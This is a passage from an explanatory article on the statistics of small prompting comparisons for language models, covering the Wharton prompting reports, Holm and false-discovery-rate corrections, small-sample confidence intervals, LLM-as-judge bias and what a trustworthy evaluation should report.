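Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested popular prompting tips in four reports in 2025. They asked each question many times under every prompt, which removes most of the noise from answers that vary between runs. All three reports in the table used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The last two also used questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers more subjects.

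| Report | Prompts | Models | Trials per question | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, politeness and formatting | 4 | 2 | 100 | 198 |
| 3, threats and tips | 9 | 5 | 25 | 198 + 100 |
| 4, expert and other personas | 12 | 6 | 25 | 198 + 300 |

In the third report, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight additions to a plain prompt on five models, including the offer of a trillion-dollar tip and a threat to kick a puppy. This gave 40 comparisons with the baseline on each benchmark, of which about two should be significant by chance. Five were significant on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro, so chance is unlikely to explain them all.

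Some of the differences have an obvious cause. One prompt contained an email threatening to shut the model down, and the Gemini models sometimes responded to the email instead of answering the question. The most notable gain, close to 10 points on MMLU-Pro for Gemini 2.0 Flash, came from a prompt about a mother's cancer treatment. That prompt also told the model it was an expert.

The fourth report, *Playing Pretend* by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), makes the expert role a plausible explanation. Expert prompts again raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, by 8.9 points when the model was told it was an engineering expert. They did not significantly help any of the other five models. This pattern looks more like a real peculiarity of one model than a false positive, although neither report tested the explanation directly.

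On GPQA, the only significant gain in the fourth report came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child (9.8 points, p = 0.005). Testing 11 alternatives to the baseline on six models gives up to 66 comparisons, and chance alone would produce one or two significant gains among that many. Basil and colleagues sensibly treat the result as a quirk rather than as advice.

*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that chain-of-thought prompting usually gave a small average gain on models without built-in reasoning and little or none on models with it. It also made answers more variable, so models sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

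Effects on single questions can be much larger than the averages. In the first report, Meincke and colleagues compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". On individual questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was up to 61 points higher with the polite version and up to 63 points higher with the command. They did not correct the p-values for having compared 198 questions. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.00025. At that threshold, 17 of the 20 differences they list remain significant.

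The swings are therefore real for these wordings and questions, but they mostly cancel out across all the questions. The share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in a majority of trials differed by 4.0 points between the two prompts (p = 0.065).

The third report describes swings of up to 36 points on single questions, but this is weaker evidence because each question had only 25 trials per prompt. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of 14 points. The largest of several hundred such differences could reach 36 points by chance.

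### Holm's correction

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it is stricter than it needs to be. Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many differences.

In their October 2026 study, *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, Alarifi and Alam had GPT-5.5 write programs for five tasks, using nine prompt styles and nine runs of each. Three tasks measured accuracy and two measured speed. For each task, they used a Kruskal–Wallis test, a rank-based version of one-way ANOVA, to check whether results differed among the nine styles.

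| Task | p | Holm threshold | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number Partitioning (speed) | 0.008 | 0.05/5 = 0.010 | 0.039 |
| Prisoner Challenge (accuracy) | 0.012 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | 0.048 |
| Message (accuracy) | 0.029 | 0.05/3 = 0.017 | 0.086 |
| Migrations (accuracy) | 0.529 | Not reached | 1 |
| Maximum Clique Size (speed) | 0.968 | Not reached | 1 |

The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats that result and all later ones as non-significant. Here 0.008 and 0.012 pass and 0.029 fails, so the number of significant tasks drops from three to two. The Bonferroni correction would have left only one, because it compares every p-value with 0.010.

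The same result can be reported as adjusted p-values. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by 5, the next by 4, and so on. It then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to equal that value, and caps all values at 1.

The thresholds can rise while the chance of any false positive stays at or below 5%. If m₀ of the tested differences are not real, at least m₀ tests are left when the procedure reaches the smallest of their p-values, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/m₀. The chance that any of these m₀ p-values falls below 0.05/m₀ is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

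The correction accounts only for the number of tests. Alarifi and Alam treat the result for Number Partitioning as tentative because they timed the programs in a fixed order on a laptop without a fan. Scores fell as the session went on, possibly because the laptop was overheating, and two of the styles were always timed last. They also used a single prompt for each style on each task, so even the result for Prisoner Challenge concerns nine particular prompts. The top style on the speed tasks also depended on the summary statistic, since one style had the highest average of mean scores and another had the highest average of medians.

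### Which tests form one family?

The result of Holm's correction depends on which tests it covers, known as the family, and researchers disagree about which tests to include. Alarifi and Alam corrected for their five tasks. Marchenko and Somov put all comparisons with the same starting prompt into one family, but corrected separately for each accuracy measure.

In the first Wharton report, one comparison of the polite and commanding prompts was significant. The share of questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly in a majority of trials was 6.6 percentage points higher with the polite prompt (p = 0.006).

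| Family | Tests | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|
| This comparison alone, if planned | 1 | 0.006 |
| Polite against commanding, two models, three standards of accuracy | 6 | 0.036 |
| All pairs of prompts in the report | 36 | 0.18 |

The argument for correcting across a large family of tests is that readers mostly hear about significant results, so the correction should cover every test that could have produced one. The argument against it is that it holds a thorough study to a stricter standard than a small one, and researchers could relax the standard by splitting their work into several papers. Larger families also make real effects harder to detect.

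A reasonable compromise is to correct for all the tests that could have supported the same claim. That means the six comparisons for the claim that politeness helps, and all 36 for the claim that some change of prompt matters. Researchers have to choose this family of tests before they see the results, since choosing it afterwards is another form of selection.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to detect in small studies. In simulations by Arawjo with right-or-wrong scores, Holm's correction had a false-positive rate of 2.3%, well below the permitted 5%, but detected the best option only 21.9% of the time. The Bonferroni correction detected it 21.0% of the time, so the choice between these two matters much less than the amount of data.

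Another approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest of m p-values is at most 0.05 × i/m, and counts the i results with the smallest p-values as significant. It had slightly more power in Arawjo's simulations, at 26.0%. For the five programming tasks, it would keep all three significant results, because the largest of their p-values, 0.029, is just below the threshold of 0.030. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a search for prompts worth testing further, where a few false leads do little harm.

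### Counting the datasets on which a gain holds

Papers often report that a method was significantly better on, say, 10 of 12 datasets. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) show in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* that such a count can be too high. They simulated comparisons of two equally good methods on 100 datasets, and in 96% of the simulations at least one dataset showed a significant advantage.

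Their alternative, replicability analysis, asks how many datasets have a real gain. It tests whether there are at least one, at least two, and so on, and stops at the first failure. With N datasets and p-values sorted from smallest to largest, the p-value for "at least u datasets" is

(N − u + 1) × p_(u),

where p_(u) is the u-th smallest. The last u that passes is a lower bound on the number of datasets with a real gain, and the chance that it is too high is at most 5%.

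Dror and colleagues applied this to two systems that classify product reviews as positive or negative, compared in 12 combinations of training and test data. Ten of the 12 differences were significant on their own. The sixth-smallest p-value, 0.0038, passes after correction (7 × 0.0038 = 0.027), but the seventh, 0.0119, fails (6 × 0.0119 = 0.071). The results therefore support a claim that the systems differ in at least six combinations, and Holm's correction identifies which six.

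If the datasets are independent, Fisher's method of combining p-values can detect real differences on more datasets than separate tests do. In a comparison of two programs that analyze sentence structure, only two of seven kinds of text showed a significant difference, but the other five p-values were all between 0.08 and 0.17. That many fairly low values are unlikely by chance, and Fisher's method gives an estimate of at least five real differences, though it doesn't identify which five. The method is unreliable when datasets overlap. In a simulation with correlated datasets and no real differences, it found a gain 23% of the time instead of 5%.

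The same analysis gives a rough count of the datasets on which RAG with 300 examples beats zero-shot prompting, if the 250 discordant items assumed earlier are spread evenly over the six datasets. One-sided tests find a significant gain on three: arithmetic, logical fallacies and fact checking. Fisher's method supports a real gain on at least two datasets. The formula above supports a gain on only one, though it very narrowly misses the threshold for at least two (p = 0.0503). The selection biases all of these counts slightly upward, and they apply only to these six datasets.

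## What should a small comparison do and report to be trusted?

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct. If researchers decide on the claim, the comparison and the analysis before they see any scores, they have less room to select results, and readers can check the paper against their plan.

### The claim and its population

A study should first state its claim, naming the method, the baseline, the models and the kinds of task, because the claim determines what the study needs most. A claim about particular tasks needs many questions, a claim about tasks in general needs many datasets, and a claim about more than one model needs several models.

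The claim also determines which datasets belong in the study. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, set rules for choosing datasets before running any model. They studied harnesses, meaning everything around a fixed model that affects its score, such as prompts, token limits and the code that reads its answers. One rule required at least 1,000 test questions. Autocast, a set of forecasting questions, had 977, so they reported its results as exploratory and gave no verdict on them. Without a rule set in advance, researchers can decide whether to count a borderline dataset after seeing its results.

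### One main comparison and the smallest gain that matters

Ten prompting configurations allow 45 pairwise comparisons. If researchers name one comparison as primary, they don't need to correct it for multiple testing, and they can still report the other 44 as exploratory. A natural primary comparison for Krazius and colleagues would have been the average of the three RAG configurations against zero-shot prompting.

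Including a trivial baseline also helps. Xu and Chen tested Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice questions about ageing and survival. With its built-in reasoning switched off, the model scored 20.3%. GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, found two prompts that raised this to 54.0% and 54.5%, and the gain held up on separate questions. But a constant answer would have scored 53.9%. On the survival questions, the model answered "yes" 95% of the time with one of GEPA's prompts and 98% with the other.

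Researchers should also state the smallest gain that would matter, such as the gain that would justify a longer prompt. Xu and Chen used a margin of five points to test the claim that a simple setting, with reasoning switched off, was not meaningfully worse than more elaborate alternatives. The claim "holds" if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above −5 points, "fails" if the whole interval lies below −5, and is "inconclusive" otherwise. For the small model SmolLM3-3B on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the simple setting scored 8.9 points lower than one alternative, with an interval from −12.9 to −5.3, so the claim failed. The same comparison was inconclusive on a smaller, separate set of GSM8K problems.

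By a similar rule, if the smallest worthwhile gain were two points, RAG's average lead over zero-shot prompting would be inconclusive, because its interval across datasets includes values both below and above two.

Xu and Chen also labelled each result by how far they had planned it. Of the 40 results in their third study, 20 were confirmatory, 10 descriptive and 10 exploratory. Their plan for the fourth study required them to record digital fingerprints of the exact prompts before the first replication call. They did not do this, so they downgraded every result to descriptive. A registered plan has limits. They changed the main comparisons of the first study twice after seeing pilot data, and they wrote the third plan knowing the pattern it would test. The plan still prevented them from choosing comparisons after seeing the test scores.

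### Datasets, questions, wordings and runs

To support a general claim, it is usually best to spend money on more datasets before more questions or repeated runs. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) measured several sources of variation in the scores of four language models answering the same kind of question in many languages. The standard deviation of the average score between languages was 5 to 12 points, depending on the model. Within a language, the standard deviation was 0.4 to 0.8 points across repeated answers and 0.6 to 1.2 points across resampled questions.

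A paired comparison removes differences in difficulty between languages, but the gaps between models also varied by language. Clarus-7B beat TowerInstruct-7B by 20.4 points in Hindi and lost to it by 6.4 in German. Across six of the languages, this gap had a standard deviation of 10.7 points, while its standard error within any one language was at most 1.7. More runs or more questions in German would not have revealed the result in Hindi.

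The best number of questions per dataset depends on what a new dataset costs. Let *c* be the cost of preparing a dataset, measured in questions run. For a fixed budget, the average gain is most precise with

n = (s/τ) × √c

questions in each dataset, where s is the standard deviation of the paired difference on one question and τ the standard deviation of the true gains between datasets. For RAG against zero-shot prompting, the earlier estimates of s and τ are about 45 and 4.3 points. If preparing a dataset costs as much as running 100 questions, the best size is about 105 questions per dataset. If it costs as much as 1,000, the best size is about 335. Beyond that, the money is better spent on another dataset.

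Running two or three wordings of each method once each is usually more informative than running one wording three times. A few repeated runs of the same wording are still useful for measuring how much the answers vary.

Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *SUDOBENCH*, which tests whether AI agents follow only authorised instructions. They reran five of their ten models five times, and single runs differed from the five-run average by a mean of 3.0 points. The benchmark also measures noise directly. It uses pairs of scenarios, and the model should carry out a request in one and refuse it in the other. Under the baseline prompt, the two scenarios look identical to the model, so it can pass a pair only if its answers vary by chance. The models passed 5.8% of pairs this way.

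### Minimum detectable effects

Siu and colleagues then added information to the prompt, such as who had written a document or what the user was allowed to do. For each model, type of scenario and kind of added information, they compared results on 45 pairs with the baseline. Their table gives the number of pairs gained and lost, an exact McNemar p-value, a confidence interval and a minimum detectable effect. For GPT-5.4, one addition gained eight pairs and lost one, a rise of 15.6 points (p = 0.039). This was below the minimum detectable effect of 16.3 points, so they advise readers to interpret it with care.

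Few papers report this much, but the minimum detectable effects are flawed. Siu and colleagues call them pre-specified, yet calculated them from the number of discordant pairs they observed. The exact test cannot reach p = 0.05 with five or fewer discordant pairs, so they reported an infinite minimum in those cases. But a larger effect would have produced more discordant pairs, so the design could still detect large effects.

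The calculation can also be too optimistic. The table gives a minimum of 12.4 points for six discordant pairs, but nobody knows before the study that there will be six. Even if every disagreement favours the new prompt, a design with 45 pairs reaches 80% power only for a true effect of about 17 points. Researchers should therefore calculate the minimum detectable effect in advance, from a pilot or an assumed rate of disagreement. After the study, the confidence interval is more informative. When one addition lowered Kimi K2.6's pass rate by 11.1 points (p = 0.23), the interval ran from −24.4 to +2.2, which does not rule out a large loss.

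### Exploring first and testing later

Researchers often don't know which choices matter, and testing every combination at full size costs too much. Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026) handled this in three stages in *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, a study of how to show microscope slides of tissue to a language model. A whole slide is too large for the model, so researchers cut it into patches. They varied patch size (four levels), magnification (three) and the number of patches (three). GPT-5 either saw all the patches together or judged each one separately, with a majority vote deciding the answer, which made 72 combinations in total.

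In the first stage, they tried all 72 on 20 slides from each of five benchmarks and ran a separate ANOVA for each benchmark. With main effects and two-way interactions, each ANOVA has 40 error degrees of freedom, which looks generous. But all 72 scores came from the same 20 slides, and the majority votes over 10 and 20 patches reused answers from the votes over 30. Weihrauch and colleagues therefore made no claims of significance and used ANOVA only to rank the factors. Their measure was omega squared,

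ω² = (SS(effect) − df(effect) × MS(error)) / (SS(total) + MS(error)),

with negative values set to zero. MS(error) is the error mean square. Omega squared is a factor's share of the variation after subtracting what chance alone would produce. For the four prompting methods and six datasets in the earlier ANOVA, this lowers the method's share from 2.8% to 1.8%.

Several patterns appeared in the first stage, but Weihrauch and colleagues pursued only the one that was large and consistent across benchmarks, the advantage of showing all patches together. In the second stage, they tested it on all 934 questions, holding the other factors at the values used in earlier papers. Showing all patches together raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 2.1 to 12.5 points. However, the 934 questions include the 100 from the first stage. Using only the other 834 would have made the test fully independent,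 with little loss of data.

They then tested all 36 remaining combinations on the full set and chose one that did well on most tasks. In the third stage, they compared this choice with the older patch settings on two more models and on 185 slides from a new source. The last column is calculated from the published standard errors, without pairing.

| Accuracy on new slides (%) | Older settings | Chosen settings | Gain | z |
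|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.7 | 36.5 | +3.8 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 32.5 | 39.7 | +7.2 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.5 | 55.9 | +23.4 | 5.1 |

All three models improved, but only Gemini's gain is clearly larger than the noise from the choice of slides. A paired test would be more sensitive, since the same slides appear under both settings. Weihrauch and colleagues suggest that the consistent improvement reflects how these models work in general, but three models are weak evidence for that. A t-test on the three gains gives t = 1.9 with two degrees of freedom and p = 0.20.

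The results table for the three models also seems to contain an error. For GPT-5 on two benchmarks, the scores with the older settings equal the majority-vote scores, although the model should have seen all patches together. On ExpertVQA, a set of questions written by pathologists, this makes the gain from better patches look like 21 points instead of about 9.

The study also shows why a baseline needs as much tuning as the new method. Earlier papers used GPT-5 as a baseline for specialised systems. On ExpertVQA, GPT-5 scored 41.4% with small patches and a majority vote, and 57.0% when an agent system let it zoom around the slide. With its best settings, it reached 63.3% without the agent. Weihrauch and colleagues picked those settings from 36 by their scores on the same questions, so luck probably inflates the 63.3% slightly. Even so, much of the agent's apparent advantage came from a poorly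 chosen baseline.

### Intervals for small samples

For right-or-wrong answers, the analysis should start from the discordant items, which one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. The usual confidence interval fails when there are very few of these. For example, if two prompts get the same 17 of 20 questions right, the estimated standard error of the difference is zero, and so is the width of the interval. Even if the prompts disagree on 10% of all similar questions, 12% of samples of 20 will contain no discordant items.

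The bootstrap, a popular alternative, has the same problem. It resamples the observed items many times, with replacement, and uses the spread of the results as the interval. If the 20 observed items contain no disagreements, no resample will contain any either.

Arawjo built the software package evalstats for samples of this size and chose its methods by simulation. For paired right-or-wrong scores, it uses the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to the number of items that only the first method got right, one to the number that only the second got right, and two to the total number of items, then applies the usual formula. On Navigate, the counts of 5 and 1 become 6 and 2, and the interval for the difference widens from [−0.4, +4.4] points to [−0.8, +4.7]. For the 20 questions without disagreements, the interval is ±12.6 points instead of ±0.

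The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference. The simulated data include deliberately difficult cases, such as disagreements that all go one way. The benchmark data are random subsets of real models' results.

| Coverage of 95% intervals | Simulated, 15 items | Simulated, 100 items | Benchmarks, 15 items | Benchmarks, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 62.9% | 88.6% | 83.0% | 95.5% |
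| BCa bootstrap | 55.1% | 85.6% | 78.2% | 94.5% |
| Bayesian paired | 98.6% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| Bonett–Price | 99.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. The evidence is convincing for 15 or 30 items. But on the benchmark data, the ordinary bootstrap reached 94.9% with 80 items, so the case for a cutoff as high as 100 rests mainly on the difficult simulations. Switching still takes little extra work, because the Bonett–Price interval is simple to calculate.

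In a demonstration, Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting customer-support tickets, using random samples of 20 tickets from a set of 120. Picking the prompt with the highest score gave the wrong one 43% of the time. With evalstats, which corrects for all 28 pairwise comparisons, almost no differences between prompts were significant at that sample size. It ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of samples of 20 tickets, compared with 97% of samples of 80. A sound method shows that a sample of 20 is too small here, although it can't make up for the missing data.

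Bowyer and colleagues had warned against normal approximations with fewer than a few hundred items and offered a Bayesian method for paired scores, the third row of the table. Arawjo prefers Bonett–Price because its coverage in the worst simulated case was 91.7%, against 89.0% for the Bayesian method, and because the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items. The Bayesian method did detect slightly more of the real differences, 24.4% against 20.4%. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Bonett–Price is a normal approximation with adjusted counts, and either method is much safer than an unadjusted normal approximation.

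Evalstats prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff that Arawjo describes as only loosely based on the simulations. The cutoff applies to the number of questions, and the simulations do not cover samples of three or six datasets.

### What a prior adds with three datasets

Some researchers use hierarchical Bayesian models, which are mixed models with prior assumptions about each quantity, when they have very few datasets. *HiBayES* (2025) applies them to evaluations with sparse data. Arawjo considers generalized linear mixed models hard to fit to small samples and uses simpler intervals instead. The two approaches mostly support different claims, because simple intervals for items don't measure variation between datasets.

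A Bayesian model can estimate that variation from three datasets, but the estimate then depends heavily on the prior. On the first three datasets, RAG's gains over zero-shot prompting were +11.5, +7.5 and −0.5 points, averaging 6.2. If we assume, as before, that the two prompts disagree on about 21% of questions, and make no prior assumption about the average gain, the interval depends on what the researcher assumes about τ, the spread of the true gains.

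| Assumption about τ | 95% interval for the average gain |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary t interval) | −9 to 21 points |
| Probably below 20 points | −4 to 17 points |
| Probably below 6 points | 1 to 12 points |

"Probably" means with 95% probability, using a half-normal prior. The scores are the same in every row, but only the last interval excludes zero. Three gains are too few to determine which prior is right, and τ remains very uncertain even with all six datasets. A good prior would come from the spread of gains in earlier studies of similar methods. Researchers should say where their prior came from and give the result under at least one other, because a conclusion that changes with the prior is not supported by the scores alone.

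### When a language model grades the answers

Many tasks have no answer key, so researchers use a language model as a judge. Significance tests on the judge's scores can be badly wrong, because it may score one prompt's style higher for reasons unrelated to quality. In Arawjo's simulated example, a new system prompt makes written feedback plainer and truly better by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge gives longer answers higher scores, and the new prompt makes answers shorter. Over 60 items, the judge's scores differed by −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98.

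Prediction-powered inference corrects this by having people grade a random subset. In its simplest form, it takes the average judge score over all items and adds the average difference between human and judge scores on the subset. With 15 human grades per prompt, the corrected gain was 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's scores agreed closely with the human ones (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the bias.

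The judge's scores still add information. If people grade N_h of N items and the correlation between human and judge scores is ρ, the result is about as precise as

N_h / (1 − ρ²(1 − N_h/N))

human grades would be on their own. With 50 human grades among 1,000 items and ρ² = 0.4, that is about 81. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per prompt and considers a judge with ρ² below 0.2 not worth using.

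### Publishing the individual answers

The 12,000 answers in the study by Krazius and colleagues would fit in one spreadsheet, with a row for each answer and columns for the dataset, question, method, wording, model, run, full response, extracted answer and score. Readers could use it to count the discordant items, run the comparisons the paper left out and try another error term.

Individual answers can also show where a gain came from. Xu and Chen divided the score difference between two settings into three parts, according to whether the scoring program could read an answer from both settings, only the first, or only the second. On GSM8K, SmolLM3-3B scored 10.8 points higher with reasoning switched off than with reasoning limited to 512 tokens.

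| Questions with a readable answer from | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|
| Only the setting without reasoning | +19.7 points |
| Only the setting with limited reasoning | −5.3 |
| Both settings | −3.6 |

The setting without reasoning scored higher because it finished more of its answers. Where both settings gave a readable answer, limited reasoning was more accurate. The token limit was the likely problem, but someone who saw only the averages might conclude that reasoning makes models worse at mathematics.

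Researchers should also publish the exact prompts. The project behind Xu and Chen's study began with a promising gain that held up on new questions. An audit later found that the program had been including the correct answer in the conversation it sent to the model. Repeating the test could not expose the mistake, because every call contained it. When Xu and Chen deliberately introduced such defects, rerunning the same program reproduced the distorted result in 9 of 20 cases, although their design largely determined the size of the distortion in seven of those nine.

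### Official guidance

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, open for comment until 31 March. The draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents, and it covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. Arawjo, who still cited it as a working draft in September 2026, says it calls for confidence intervals to quantify uncertainty. Arawjo criticizes such guidelines for often leaving the choice of method to the evaluator, which matters most when samples are small.

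### Writing up the result

A results paragraph comparing RAG with zero-shot prompting could read as follows, where b and c stand for counts that can only come from the individual answers.

> This study compared RAG with 300 examples with zero-shot prompting on GPT-4o-mini, using 200 questions from each of six datasets, one wording of each prompt and one run. RAG averaged 78.3% and zero-shot prompting 74.5%, a gain of 3.8 points. Gains on single datasets ranged from −2.5 points (BoolQ) to +11.5 (Elementary Math QA). For similar datasets, the 95% interval for the average gain is −1.8 to 9.5 points (paired t-test, five degrees of freedom, p = 0.14). The result is inconclusive because this interval includes both no gain and gains well above the two points that would justify the longer prompt. RAG alone was right on b of the 1,200 questions and zero-shot prompting alone on c. The comparison is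 exploratory because RAG with 300 examples had the highest average of nine alternatives. The results do not show how the gain would change with other models. The supplement contains every prompt, response and score.

The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of evidence supports. Every row except the one on the best of many prompts applies only if the researchers planned the comparison or corrected for the others they made.

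| Evidence | Strongest sentence |
|---|---|
| A higher score in one run, with no test | "Prompt A answered more of these questions correctly in this run." |
| A significant paired test on one dataset and model | "Prompt A beats prompt B for this model on questions like these." |
| A significant average gain, judged against variation between datasets | "Prompt A beats prompt B on average for this model on datasets like these." |
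| A significant average gain, judged against variation between datasets, models and wordings | "Method A beats method B on average for models and datasets like these." |
| A significant difference between the gains on two models | "Prompt A helps the first model more than the second on questions like these." |
| An interval that includes both no gain and a worthwhile gain | "The comparison is inconclusive, and the gain could be anywhere in this interval." |
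| A 90% interval wholly inside a margin fixed in advance | "The average difference is smaller than the margin." |
| The best of many prompts, scored on the questions used to choose it | "This prompt is worth testing on new questions." |
| A share of variation from an exploratory ANOVA | "The method accounted for this share of the variation among these scores." |
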